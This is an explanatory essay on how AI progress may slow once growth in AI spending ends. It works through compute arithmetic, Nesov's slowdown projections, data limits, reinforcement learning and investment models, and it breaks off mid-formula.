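# AI progress after the growth in spending ends

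## What drives AI progress, and why one of the drivers must weaken

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities from training, in which computers adjust the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until the model does well on a large set of examples and tasks. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. More training compute has generally meant better models, so developers have bought more of it every year. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

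Most of that growth has come from bigger budgets. Budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever, and people who study AI disagree about what will happen to progress when budgets grow more slowly. Understanding the disagreement requires a little arithmetic and a way to separate the causes of progress.

### Money, hardware and methods

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, names compute, algorithms and data as the inputs to AI progress. This section splits compute into two parts because they have different limits. The first is how much a developer spends on the chips, buildings and power for training. The second is price-performance, the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, which rises as engineers design better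 chips.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that compute constrains general-purpose models more tightly than data does, and that existing text, images and video, along with AI-generated data, will supply larger training runs for some years.

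Multiply the three inputs together and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = money spent × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

The first two terms give training compute in plain FLOP. The last converts it into the computation a developer using older methods would have needed for the same result. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of AI and the economy, uses this construction. It defines H as hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year per dollar, and S as software efficiency, in effective FLOP per actual FLOP, so a yearly supply of one effective FLOP costs 1/(H × S) dollars. *GATE* calculates H for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, so H is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. If researchers then double the efficiency of their algorithms, S rises from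 1 to 2, and the same chip yields 2 × 10¹⁸ effective FLOP per year per dollar.

A company can use a better algorithm on all the chips it already owns, but it has to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware.

Effective compute is a simplification, as the GATE paper acknowledges. It treats all algorithmic progress as a single number, although some methods help large models more than small ones, and it leaves out the supply of data. Its growth is also hard to measure because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The studies GATE relies on find that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7x to 2.5x a year, while Bengio and colleagues give 2x to 6x.

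### Growth rates multiply

Because the inputs multiply together, their growth rates do too. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) compares two generations of training system, meaning the linked chips, buildings and power that a company uses to train one frontier model. A typical 2024 system had about 100,000 H100 chips, cost $4–5 billion and performed 10²⁰ operations a second. The system then planned for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, for 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 next-generation chips, cost $22–28 billion and perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second. Over those two years, cost rises about 5.5-fold, or 2.35x a year, and computation per dollar doubles, or 1.42x a year. Multiplying the two annual rates gives 3.3x a year, which produces the elevenfold rise in capacity over two years.

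The agreement is partly built in, since Nesov estimated the cost of the newer system from the price of its racks. But other data show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x, which multiply to 5.2x, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that it measures directly. (The periods do not quite match because the chip figure starts in 2023.) Epoch AI's rates are higher than Nesov's because they include growth from longer training runs, while Nesov looked only at machine capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fits trends to the ten leading systems at each date from 2019 to 2025. It splits annual growth of 2.5x differently, into 1.6x from more chips and 1.6x from faster ones. Hardware cost in the same data rose 1.9x a year, so performance per dollar must have risen about 1.3x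 a year.

### What "times slower" means

Suppose that spending stops growing and everything else continues as before. In Nesov's example, the growth of compute then drops from 3.3x a year to 1.42x. What matters is how much longer a given increase in compute takes. Neither the ratio of the growth factors, 2.3, nor the ratio of the percentage growth rates, 5.6 (234% a year against 42%), measures this.

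If compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes log X / log g years to grow by a factor X. A thousandfold increase takes 5.7 years at 3.3x a year and 19.7 years at 1.42x, which is 3.4 times as long. That ratio is the same for any X, because X cancels out, so "times slower" has to mean the ratio of the logarithms of the growth factors. Nesov compares the longer trend of 3.55x a year from 2022 to 2026 with 1.4x, and gets a slowdown of 3.7 times.

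Doubling times and orders of magnitude (factors of ten) are already logarithmic, so dividing them compares growth rates directly. According to Epoch AI's figures, training compute doubles every 5.2 months and chip performance per dollar every 1.7 years, so compute grows about 3.9 times as fast. In orders of magnitude, the rates are 0.7 and 0.17 a year, a ratio of 4.1, which differs from 3.9 because of rounding.

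Some evidence suggests that ability also follows the logarithm, so that multiplying the inputs by the same factor adds roughly the same amount of ability each time. Since September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, while compute was multiplying. Other things changed in those years too, so we can't tell from this trend how many points a tenfold increase in compute would add by itself.

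Logarithms also show how much of the growth in compute is owed to money:

| Source | Money | Price-performance | Compute | Money's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, training systems | 2.35x | 1.42x | 3.3x | 71% |
| Epoch AI, training runs | 3.5x | 1.49x | 5x | about 76% |
| Pilz and colleagues, leading supercomputers | 1.9x | 1.3x | 2.5x | 70% |

The shares are calculated from the published rates. The three datasets differ considerably in what they count, so it is reassuring that money's share is at least 70% in all of them.

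The slowdown in effective compute would be milder, provided that algorithms keep improving. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, a value inside the published range, effective compute rises tenfold a year with growing budgets (2.35 × 1.42 × 3) and 4.3-fold with flat ones (1.42 × 3), so a given increase takes only 1.6 times as long. But this calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the old rate without a growing stock of chips for testing their ideas. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that algorithmic innovation itself depends on compute. If it does, the slowdown would be larger than calculated here, and much of the later argument depends on whether this is the case.

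### Why spending growth has to end

Worldwide investment in AI will reach about $1 trillion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). If it then grows by 80% a year, it will reach $1.8 trillion in 2027, $3.2 trillion in 2028, $5.8 trillion in 2029 and $10.5 trillion in 2030. That growth rate is plausible, since Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) reports that the biggest technology companies are on course to double their AI spending this year.

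The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. AI investment today is a little under 1% of that, and the sum for 2030 would be about 8% of it. The economy will be larger by then, and the IMF projects output of $158 trillion for 2031, but AI investment growing at 80% a year would reach $19 trillion that year, or 12% of output. If both trends continued, the world would be spending more on AI in 2035 than it produces.

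Even if spending grows more slowly, it still passes $10 trillion, in 2033 at 40% a year or in 2039 at 20%. The IMF forecasts that the world economy will grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 after inflation (The Straits Times, *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, 2026). Anything that grows much faster than the economy must eventually slow down or raise the growth of the whole economy. The second possibility is serious, and some of the views below depend on it, but the IMF's projections do not include it.

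Training compute could grow faster than the world's installed AI computing capacity for a while by taking a larger share of it. When Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* was written, a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of that capacity while it ran, which left room for a fortyfold increase. *AI in 2030* projected that training compute would grow 4x to 5x a year and installed capacity 2.3x. At those rates, a single run would occupy every AI chip in the world after five to seven years, leaving none to serve customers.

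### The S-shaped curve of adoption

Arithmetic shows that the growth in spending must end, but not how. Growth usually slows gradually rather than stopping abruptly at a ceiling. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them.

The simplest version is the logistic curve. Let N be the present level of adoption, K the ceiling and r the early rate of growth. Then

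dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and can be ignored. Growth is then proportional to N, which makes it exponential. Early users bring in other users, and early profits bring in investors. As N nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. The table compares a technology that begins at 1% of its ceiling and grows at first by 80% a year with an exponential that has the same start.

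| Years elapsed | Exponential, as % of the ceiling | S-curve, as % of the ceiling | S-curve's growth in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 72% |
| 8 | 110 | 53 | 38% |
| 12 | 1,157 | 92 | 6% |

After four years the two paths differ by less than 10%. Estimates of AI investment vary by more than that, depending on what they include. Analysts expect about $800 billion this year from the large American cloud companies alone, while Goldman Sachs estimates $1 trillion worldwide. So an observer early on the curve cannot tell from spending data alone whether a ceiling is near, let alone how high it is.

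In AI, the curve has several layers because companies are still adding users, finding new uses for each user and attracting new investors. The adoption phase is the period when this lets spending grow much faster than the economy. It is followed by a spending plateau, when spending grows no faster than the economy or not at all. Companies may still spend one or several trillion dollars a year during the plateau, but spending no longer adds to the growth of compute. Compute then enters hardware-only growth, rising only as price-performance improves.

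At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, Bengio and colleagues report. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Many people have yet to start using AI, but many of them have little money to spend on it. On the supply side, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This may be the start of a lasting slowdown, or 2023 may have been an unusual year, when the success of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100 set off a rush of buying from a low base.

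### What would follow if investment fell short

Spending could also stop growing well before the economy forces it to, if investors lose patience. Bengio and colleagues, in their section on bottlenecks, see this as a potential ceiling on progress. They write that a frontier training run already costs about $500 million in computing resources, and that the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. Consumers on average still put little trust in AI, and many companies struggle to use it, so investing hundreds of billions of dollars is a bet on uncertain returns. If the revenue doesn't come, companies may sharply cut their investment in scaling. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then "slow substantially", and gains in ability would have to come more from algorithms than from larger machines.

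They don't put a number on "substantially". If budgets merely go flat, the rate falls from 5x a year to Epoch AI's 1.49x, which is a fourfold slowdown by the logarithm rule. They also don't call such a slowdown the likely outcome, and present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In one, progress stalls, and a large drop in investment is one possible cause. In another, progress slows, partly because investors are disappointed. In the other two, progress continues at its recent pace or speeds up. They judge all four plausible, and experts are far from agreeing on which is most likely.

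### Three views of what comes next

A takeoff is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI systems do AI research and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A time horizon is a measure of AI ability from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

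One view, exemplified by Nesov's projection, is that spending levels off before AI has transformed the economy, and progress then slows for decades to the pace at which hardware gets cheaper. A second is that AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion, so spending keeps growing and levels off later, at a much higher level. The third is that AI systems take over AI research before the money runs short, and the resulting takeoff makes the present industry obsolete, including its models and spending plans.

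## The view that progress falls back to the pace of hardware

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, set out this view most fully in *Slowdown After 2028*, published by the start of May 2025. He concludes that if AI does not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, developers will not be able to keep raising their budgets, and training compute will take until about 2050 to repeat the growth of 2022 to 2028. The argument is easy to check because it uses only a few estimates and some multiplication.

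### The projection step by step

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov compares that system with its successors and extends the trend in cost.

| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
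| 2028, on trend | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030, on trend | – | – | $770 billion |

Capacity grows about 155-fold between 2022 and 2026. Nesov rounds this to 160, which gives an annual rate of 3.55x (the fourth root of 160). The number of A100s comes from rumours that range from 20,000 to 25,000, but either end gives an annual rate between 3.5x and 3.7x.

If costs keep rising 5.5-fold every two years, a training system that costs about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one that costs $140 billion in 2028 and one that costs $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thinks the 2030 one probably can't be built unless AI has become much more capable by then. The $770 billion for one company's training system would be about three quarters of what Goldman Sachs expects the whole world to invest in AI this year.

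Suppose, then, that budgets stop growing in 2028. Six years at 3.55x have by then multiplied compute by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000. From that point only price-performance improves, at 1.4x a year, and the time needed for another 2,000-fold increase is

log 2,000 / log 1.4 = 22.6 years

which leads to about 2050.

With other plausible inputs, the second 2,000-fold increase still takes between 17 and 29 years. Epoch AI's more recent figure for price-performance, 1.49x a year, gives 19 years, while the 1.3x implied by Pilz and colleagues' data on supercomputers gives 29. If budgets keep up with an economy growing at 3% a year, the increase takes 21 years, and a commenter's estimate from chip supply, 1.56x a year, gives 17. The weak point is the assumption that budgets stop growing quickly after 2028. If they keep growing by 50% a year, the increase takes only about ten years.

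*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, gives a shorter version of the budget argument, with a $900 billion system in 2030 and growth slowing by a factor of about 3.3. Other forecasts attribute a slowdown to different causes. In 2024 some people expected growth to slow straight after GPT-5 because a single site could not draw enough electricity, a limit that developers can ease by training across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* attributes the slowdown to construction schedules. Larger systems take longer to build, and investors who are unsure of their returns would rather build a little, see what it earns and then decide again. Growth would therefore taper off rather than drop at once, as it does in Nesov's calculation.

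Nesov's calculation also leaves out better algorithms. He justifies this in the notes by arguing that many improvements in AI methods help the models of their time but stop mattering a few years later, whereas cheaper hardware helps every later model. The gains from such improvements therefore do not multiply, just as a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. As evidence he cites a direct comparison of the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an improved version from six years later. The newer version needed about a fifth of the compute for the same result, an improvement of about 1.3x a year, far below the usual estimates of 3x to 4x.

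One commenter objected that most known improvements, including the transformer, have kept helping at larger scales. Nesov acknowledges that the comparison also left out some important advances. Even his low figure of 1.3x a year for algorithmic improvement, if it holds before and after the plateau, means that growth in effective compute slows by a factor of 2.5 rather than 3.8.

### The shortage of text

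Nesov adds that the second 2,000-fold increase would buy less than the first because developers will have used up the available text. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, a first phase in which they practise predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. A standard approximation for the compute this takes is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in use for each token, and D is the number of tokens. For any given amount of compute there is a best ratio r of tokens to parameters. Substituting D = r × N gives the amount of text that a developer should use:

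D = √(r × C / 6)

Researchers once put r, the number of training tokens needed per active parameter, at about 20, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 model raised the estimate to 40. Many leading models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. This saves compute but requires more training text. According to the measurements that *Slowdown After 2028* relies on, a model that activates one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter, which brings r to 240.

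With r at 240, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the Abilene system could do, needs 400 trillion tokens. The run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov projected for 2028 or 2029 needs 1,400 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering for quality.

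Developers can use the same text more than once. In experiments on smaller datasets, up to five passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and up to fifteen were still of some use. The 2028 run would need fourteen passes through 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov thought would probably not work well. After that the shortage worsens slowly, because the amount of text needed rises with the square root of compute. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would require 45 times as much text.

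Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) makes the shortage look more manageable. It assumes 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text, and makes up the shortfall partly by repeating them and partly by using a larger model.

| Model year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Shortfall | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | none | 1 |
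| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75x | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5x | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15x | 3.9 |

Even the 2031 model makes only four passes over its data, few enough that repetition does little harm. Between the 2026 and 2028 models, raw compute rises 15-fold, and a better design would double that to an effective 30-fold, but Nesov guesses that the lack of data may cut it to 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a loss of about an eighth. The shortage of text therefore slows further growth, but only slightly until 2028. The effect could be smaller still, since outsiders don't know how much data the leading companies hold. One commenter on the post noted that it may include a great deal of code, images and video.

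### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

A shortage of text would matter less if models could learn as much from practice. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and training then makes the model more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a working method in the report on its R1 model. In spring 2025, however, Nesov saw signs that this training might only draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, pretraining would limit what this training could achieve, and a slowdown in pretraining would slow AI progress overall.

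In an experiment called s1, a model trained on just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning reached about the level of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the model presumably knew the mathematics already and only had to learn to use it.

The other sign came from a Tsinghua University study, *Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). It compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models, which had not had reinforcement learning, overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Changing the training method hardly moved the crossover point, and longer training lowered it slightly.

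A made-up example shows how this can happen. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, and training produces a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 70% and the base model about 1%. With 120 attempts, both solve about 70%, and with 400 the base model solves about 98%. Training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve at all.

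But drawing out old abilities can still produce new results. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model completes the proof in more than a third of its attempts. Training taught it no new steps, but it can now produce a proof that people would probably never have seen from the base model.

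By 2026 Nesov had changed his mind. In a comment under *Sparks of RSI?*, a post about AI agents that improve themselves, he noted that reinforcement learning had brought even relatively small models such as DeepSeek-V3 to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that language models had solved some open technical problems. He concluded that the training is "more than mere elicitation" and probably enough for the deep skills that general intelligence requires. These successes show that any ceiling is much higher than a few hundred attempts by a 2025 base model had suggested, but they don't refute the Tsinghua study, because they don't show what the base models could have done in thousands of attempts.

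This removes one premise of the original argument. If reinforcement learning can add abilities, a developer with a fixed training system can still make progress by setting more and better problems. However, the method needs tasks that a program can check, and Nesov observes that the resulting abilities are uneven, which makes the models less useful than their best results suggest. Reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of compute, so flat budgets would slow it too.

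### How Nesov revised the projection

The same comment in *Sparks of RSI?*, written in March 2026 or later, gives a new schedule that replaces the single sharp slowdown of the 2025 version with two gentler ones. Under this schedule, compute available to individual AI companies keeps growing at 2x to 4x a year until about 2029, more slowly from 2029 to 2035, and more slowly still after that.

Some of the change comes from money. Nesov thinks the success of reinforcement learning made it more likely that an AI company will earn $100 billion a year before 2030, enough to support training systems that draw 2 to 5 gigawatts of power. He also considers revenue of $1 trillion a year plausible by 2030 to 2032. That could pay for a system of 30 to 50 gigawatts, although suppliers would probably need until the mid-2030s to deliver it.

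Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, accounts for much of the rest. The 2022–2026 trend implied a training system of about 5 gigawatts in 2028, and Nesov found no sign that anyone was planning one. But Nvidia designed Rubin to train models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and he estimates that this yields two to four times as much computation per gigawatt as he had expected. A 2-gigawatt system would then be enough to stay on trend. However, chip designers can't keep halving the length of numbers for long.

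*Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* projects that pretraining compute for the largest models will grow by 3.9x a year from 2023 to 2028 and by 2.2x a year from 2028 to 2031, when it reaches 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2025 projection, continued at 1.4x a year, gives roughly half as much for 2031. The newer total is close to a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Nesov's rough guess is that the improvement from the 2028 model to the 2031 model will be about two thirds as large as the improvement from the 2026 model to the 2028 model. Because the later improvement takes three years instead of two, yearly progress would be a little under half as fast.

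*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (Nesov, 2026) argues that the main obstacle shifts from money to chip production. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Chipmakers print their most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the supply of these machines does not double every year. Nor can each machine provide much more computation, because transistors have almost stopped shrinking. Nesov therefore expects the largest slowdown after 2032, when companies will be retiring old chips nearly as fast as they install new ones. If factories make the same number of chips every year and each chip lasts five years, the total in use stops rising after the fifth year, however much customers will pay.

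In his estimates for a single leading AI company, the slowdown begins earlier. The company's computing capacity rises from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 17 in 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030. It grows by factors of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, after tripling in each of the preceding years. Multiplying the compute behind the 2031 model by another thousand would take about 10,000 gigawatts of the chips then in use, far more than all the world's power stations now generate.

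Commenters on the post disputed the shortage. One argued that TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, will plan better after failing to build enough factory space for 2026 and 2027, and that Google's chips and Chinese producers will add to supply. Nesov replied that more factories don't help without more lithography machines, and that newer manufacturing processes use more machine time per wafer. His answer explains why growth can't stay at its present rate, but not how far it will fall, since the supply of machines can also grow.

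The revision also shortens the slow period, from two decades at the pace of hardware to one decade or a little more. Nesov expects AI systems to become capable of running AI development between 2028 and 2032, but to learn slowly, because each round of learning means training another model, which takes weeks or months. During those years they would make robots widely useful, and robots would build more robots. If the robot industry reached the scale of today's car industry by 2034 to 2039 and then doubled every year, it could multiply the world's computing capacity a thousandfold by 2044 to 2050. Nesov presents this as the longest a takeoff could take without a ban or some other disruption. He made the best-known argument for a long slowdown, but he gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032, which would preempt it.

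### The yearly chance of a breakthrough

A slowdown in compute growth matters most if it also makes a breakthrough less likely in any given year. Nesov's comment in *Sparks of RSI?* explains how it could. He places most of his probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do nearly any intellectual work, on discoveries that become possible only with more compute. Some follow quickly because they are easy at the new scale, while others need a human idea and take several years. Both kinds depend on more compute, so fewer become possible each year when compute grows slowly.

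Nesov puts the chance of AGI at about 10% a year in 2027–2032, with the first 10% covering 2026 and 2027 together. He puts it notably lower in 2032–2038 and lower again afterwards. His median arrival date is 2032–2033, which is consistent with the yearly figures if each 10% is the chance of AGI in that period given that it hasn't arrived earlier. Six such periods give 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, by the end of 2032. Adding the six figures instead would give 60% and put the median a year earlier.

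In a simple model, AGI arrives when compute crosses some unknown level, and every tenfold range of compute is equally likely to contain that level. The yearly chance of AGI is then proportional to the logarithm of compute's yearly growth factor. This chance is 3.8 times lower when compute grows 1.4x a year than when it grows 3.55x, so a yearly chance of 10% drops to 2.7%. The table applies the same ratio to other starting values, with the drop at the end of 2032.

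| Chance per period to 2032 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | When the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 50% | end of 2032 |
| 10% | 47% | 2035 |
| 8% | 39% | 2041 |
| 5% | 26% | 2061 |

In this model, lowering the yearly chance of AGI from 11% to 8%, a difference too small to defend from evidence, delays the median by nine years. The median is this sensitive because about half the probability falls before the slowdown and the rest is spread thinly over decades. Forecasters who broadly agree about AI can therefore give very different dates. A median in the early 2030s is also little guide to how much longer AGI would take if it failed to arrive by then.

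Nesov's own forecast departs from the model by keeping the yearly chance at 10% until 2032. According to his mid-2026 figures, growth in pretraining compute slows from 3.9x to 2.2x a year after 2028, which should cut the chance to about 6%. He kept it at 10% partly because, when he made the forecast, he expected fast growth to last until 2029, and partly to allow time for people to exploit the compute they already have. That allowance is reasonable, and another commenter expects progress in general to slow two or three years after compute does. But the more the probability depends on ideas that people find later with existing compute, the less it depends on how much compute grows in a given year.

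History offers some support for the link between hardware and progress. When Nesov remarked that transformers had in a sense taken more than 60 years to invent, a reader answered that nobody could have used them before the hardware existed, because even a minimal one needs tens of millions of parameters. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is evidence against the link. It reached Olympiad gold with relatively small models, so developers had lacked a method, which they could have applied without the largest training systems of the day.

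Nesov believes the most important missing method today is continual learning, a model's ability to learn new skills as it works without damaging its old ones. He calls it a very old problem and thinks it could go unsolved for another 15 years. He also thinks existing compute is already enough for a takeoff to go far once such a breakthrough comes. If he is right about both, the chance of solving the problem in a given year depends mainly on how many good ideas researchers can try. If spending plateaued, researchers would have more chips than ever, and their stock would still grow by 40% a year. The yearly chance of a solution would then fall much less than the threshold model predicts, unless researchers need rapidly growing compute to keep finding ideas.

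## The view that spending keeps growing, and the evidence on when it stops

Nesov's long slow period begins only when budgets stop growing, and they may keep growing if AI revenue funds the expansion. A better model brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces a better model. If every round earns enough to finance the next, today's budgets are a poor guide to the eventual limit on spending.

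### How AI could pay for its own growth

*AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, makes the case for continued growth. It extends past trends to the end of the decade and looks for anything that would break them. If training compute keeps growing 4x to 5x a year, as it has since 2010, the largest model of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest models when the study appeared. Training it on the biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have taken more than 3,000 years. The hardware would cost about $200 billion, roughly a quarter of Nesov's figure for 2030.

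At the time of the study, the leading developers earned billions of dollars a year, and their revenue was growing about 3x a year. At that rate, they would earn hundreds of billions a year before 2030. Investors could use each year's sales to judge whether the next expansion made sense, so none would have to make a single enormous bet. Epoch AI thinks revenue can grow this much if AI speeds up a meaningful share of remote work, since a general rise in productivity would be worth trillions of dollars.

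Training models and serving customers both take chips. Epoch AI expects both uses to grow together, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an answer of the same quality. In its example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering customers. With current models it could get the same quality from 10 units of each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. More customers therefore give a company a reason to train a larger model.

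Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty in its forecast. If AI abilities stopped improving, developers might give up on larger training runs and make their money by serving existing models cheaply. Spending could also rise above the trend. In the *GATE* model, where a large enough training run can automate all work, optimal investment soon exceeds a tenth of world output. The model implies that investors should put $25 trillion into AI today, but Epoch AI calls this dubious in its article on construction schedules.

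The loop would break in a funding winter, a few years in which investors refuse to pay for further expansion. Forecasters who expect AI to soon take over AI research think a funding winter is possible but unlikely. They believe AI companies are close to automating this research and much of white-collar work, and that revenue and valuations will keep rising quickly as long as this is true. They think chips, power and factories slow growth, but not enough to rule out the rates they forecast. They also expect that companies able to automate AI research would soon have robots that can build and run power plants, chip factories and mines.

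On this view, whether investors are right to keep paying depends on how soon the technology can automate work. If automation is five years further off than the companies think, they will have to finance those five years by selling less capable products. A critic of the argument therefore asked for measures that could show in advance how far off automation is, such as the time horizon a model would need before it could do most legal work. The critic also pointed to shocks from outside the industry, such as a war over Taiwan.

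### What companies' investment implies about their expectations

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer what managers expect from what they spend. They calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for the investments of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even. In their model the output of the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

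where K is the stock of equipment, z is productivity and α, the share of income that goes to capital, is one third. Companies add equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation, 25% a year, and the 15% return that investors require. The amount of equipment worth owning then rises in proportion to z.

In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If that only replaced what had worn out, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Suppose productivity jumps by a factor m at the start. The companies must cover a year's depreciation on the old stock, raise the stock to m times its former size, and then cover three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

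2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

This gives m = 2.7. Unless AI-sector productivity rises about 2.7-fold, the investments lose money.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
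| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The last column matters most for the future of compute. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will invest $1,090 billion in 2027. If no further jump comes, yearly investment later settles 60% below that, even if the first jump was real and the equipment paid for itself, because companies that own as much equipment as they want only replace what wears out. With one further jump, investment settles just 9% above the 2027 level. The model includes a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. Without one, the stock stays level in dollars in both cases, and compute grows only as chips improve. AI spending can therefore level off around 2030 even if AI is a commercial success.

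The probabilities in the table are assumptions, not estimates. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty. The factor of 2.7 comes from data, but it measures what managers appear to believe, and they may be as wrong as the companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They may also be overspending because each hopes to win the same customers. For individual companies, the required rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon and 6.1-fold for Oracle. If the required rise does not happen, Wachter and Wachter write, the present construction will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

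They consider American railways the closest precedent. The network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and shrank only after cars and highways replaced it. The comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect, because track built too early could still be used when traffic arrived decades later, whereas a chip loses most of its value within about four years.

### Whether larger training runs stay profitable

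Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much a single developer of large language models (LLMs) should spend on training. The developer in their theory has no competitors. It chooses the size of its model, n, the amount of training data, d, and the number of tokens it sells, t, so as to maximise

profit = p × t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

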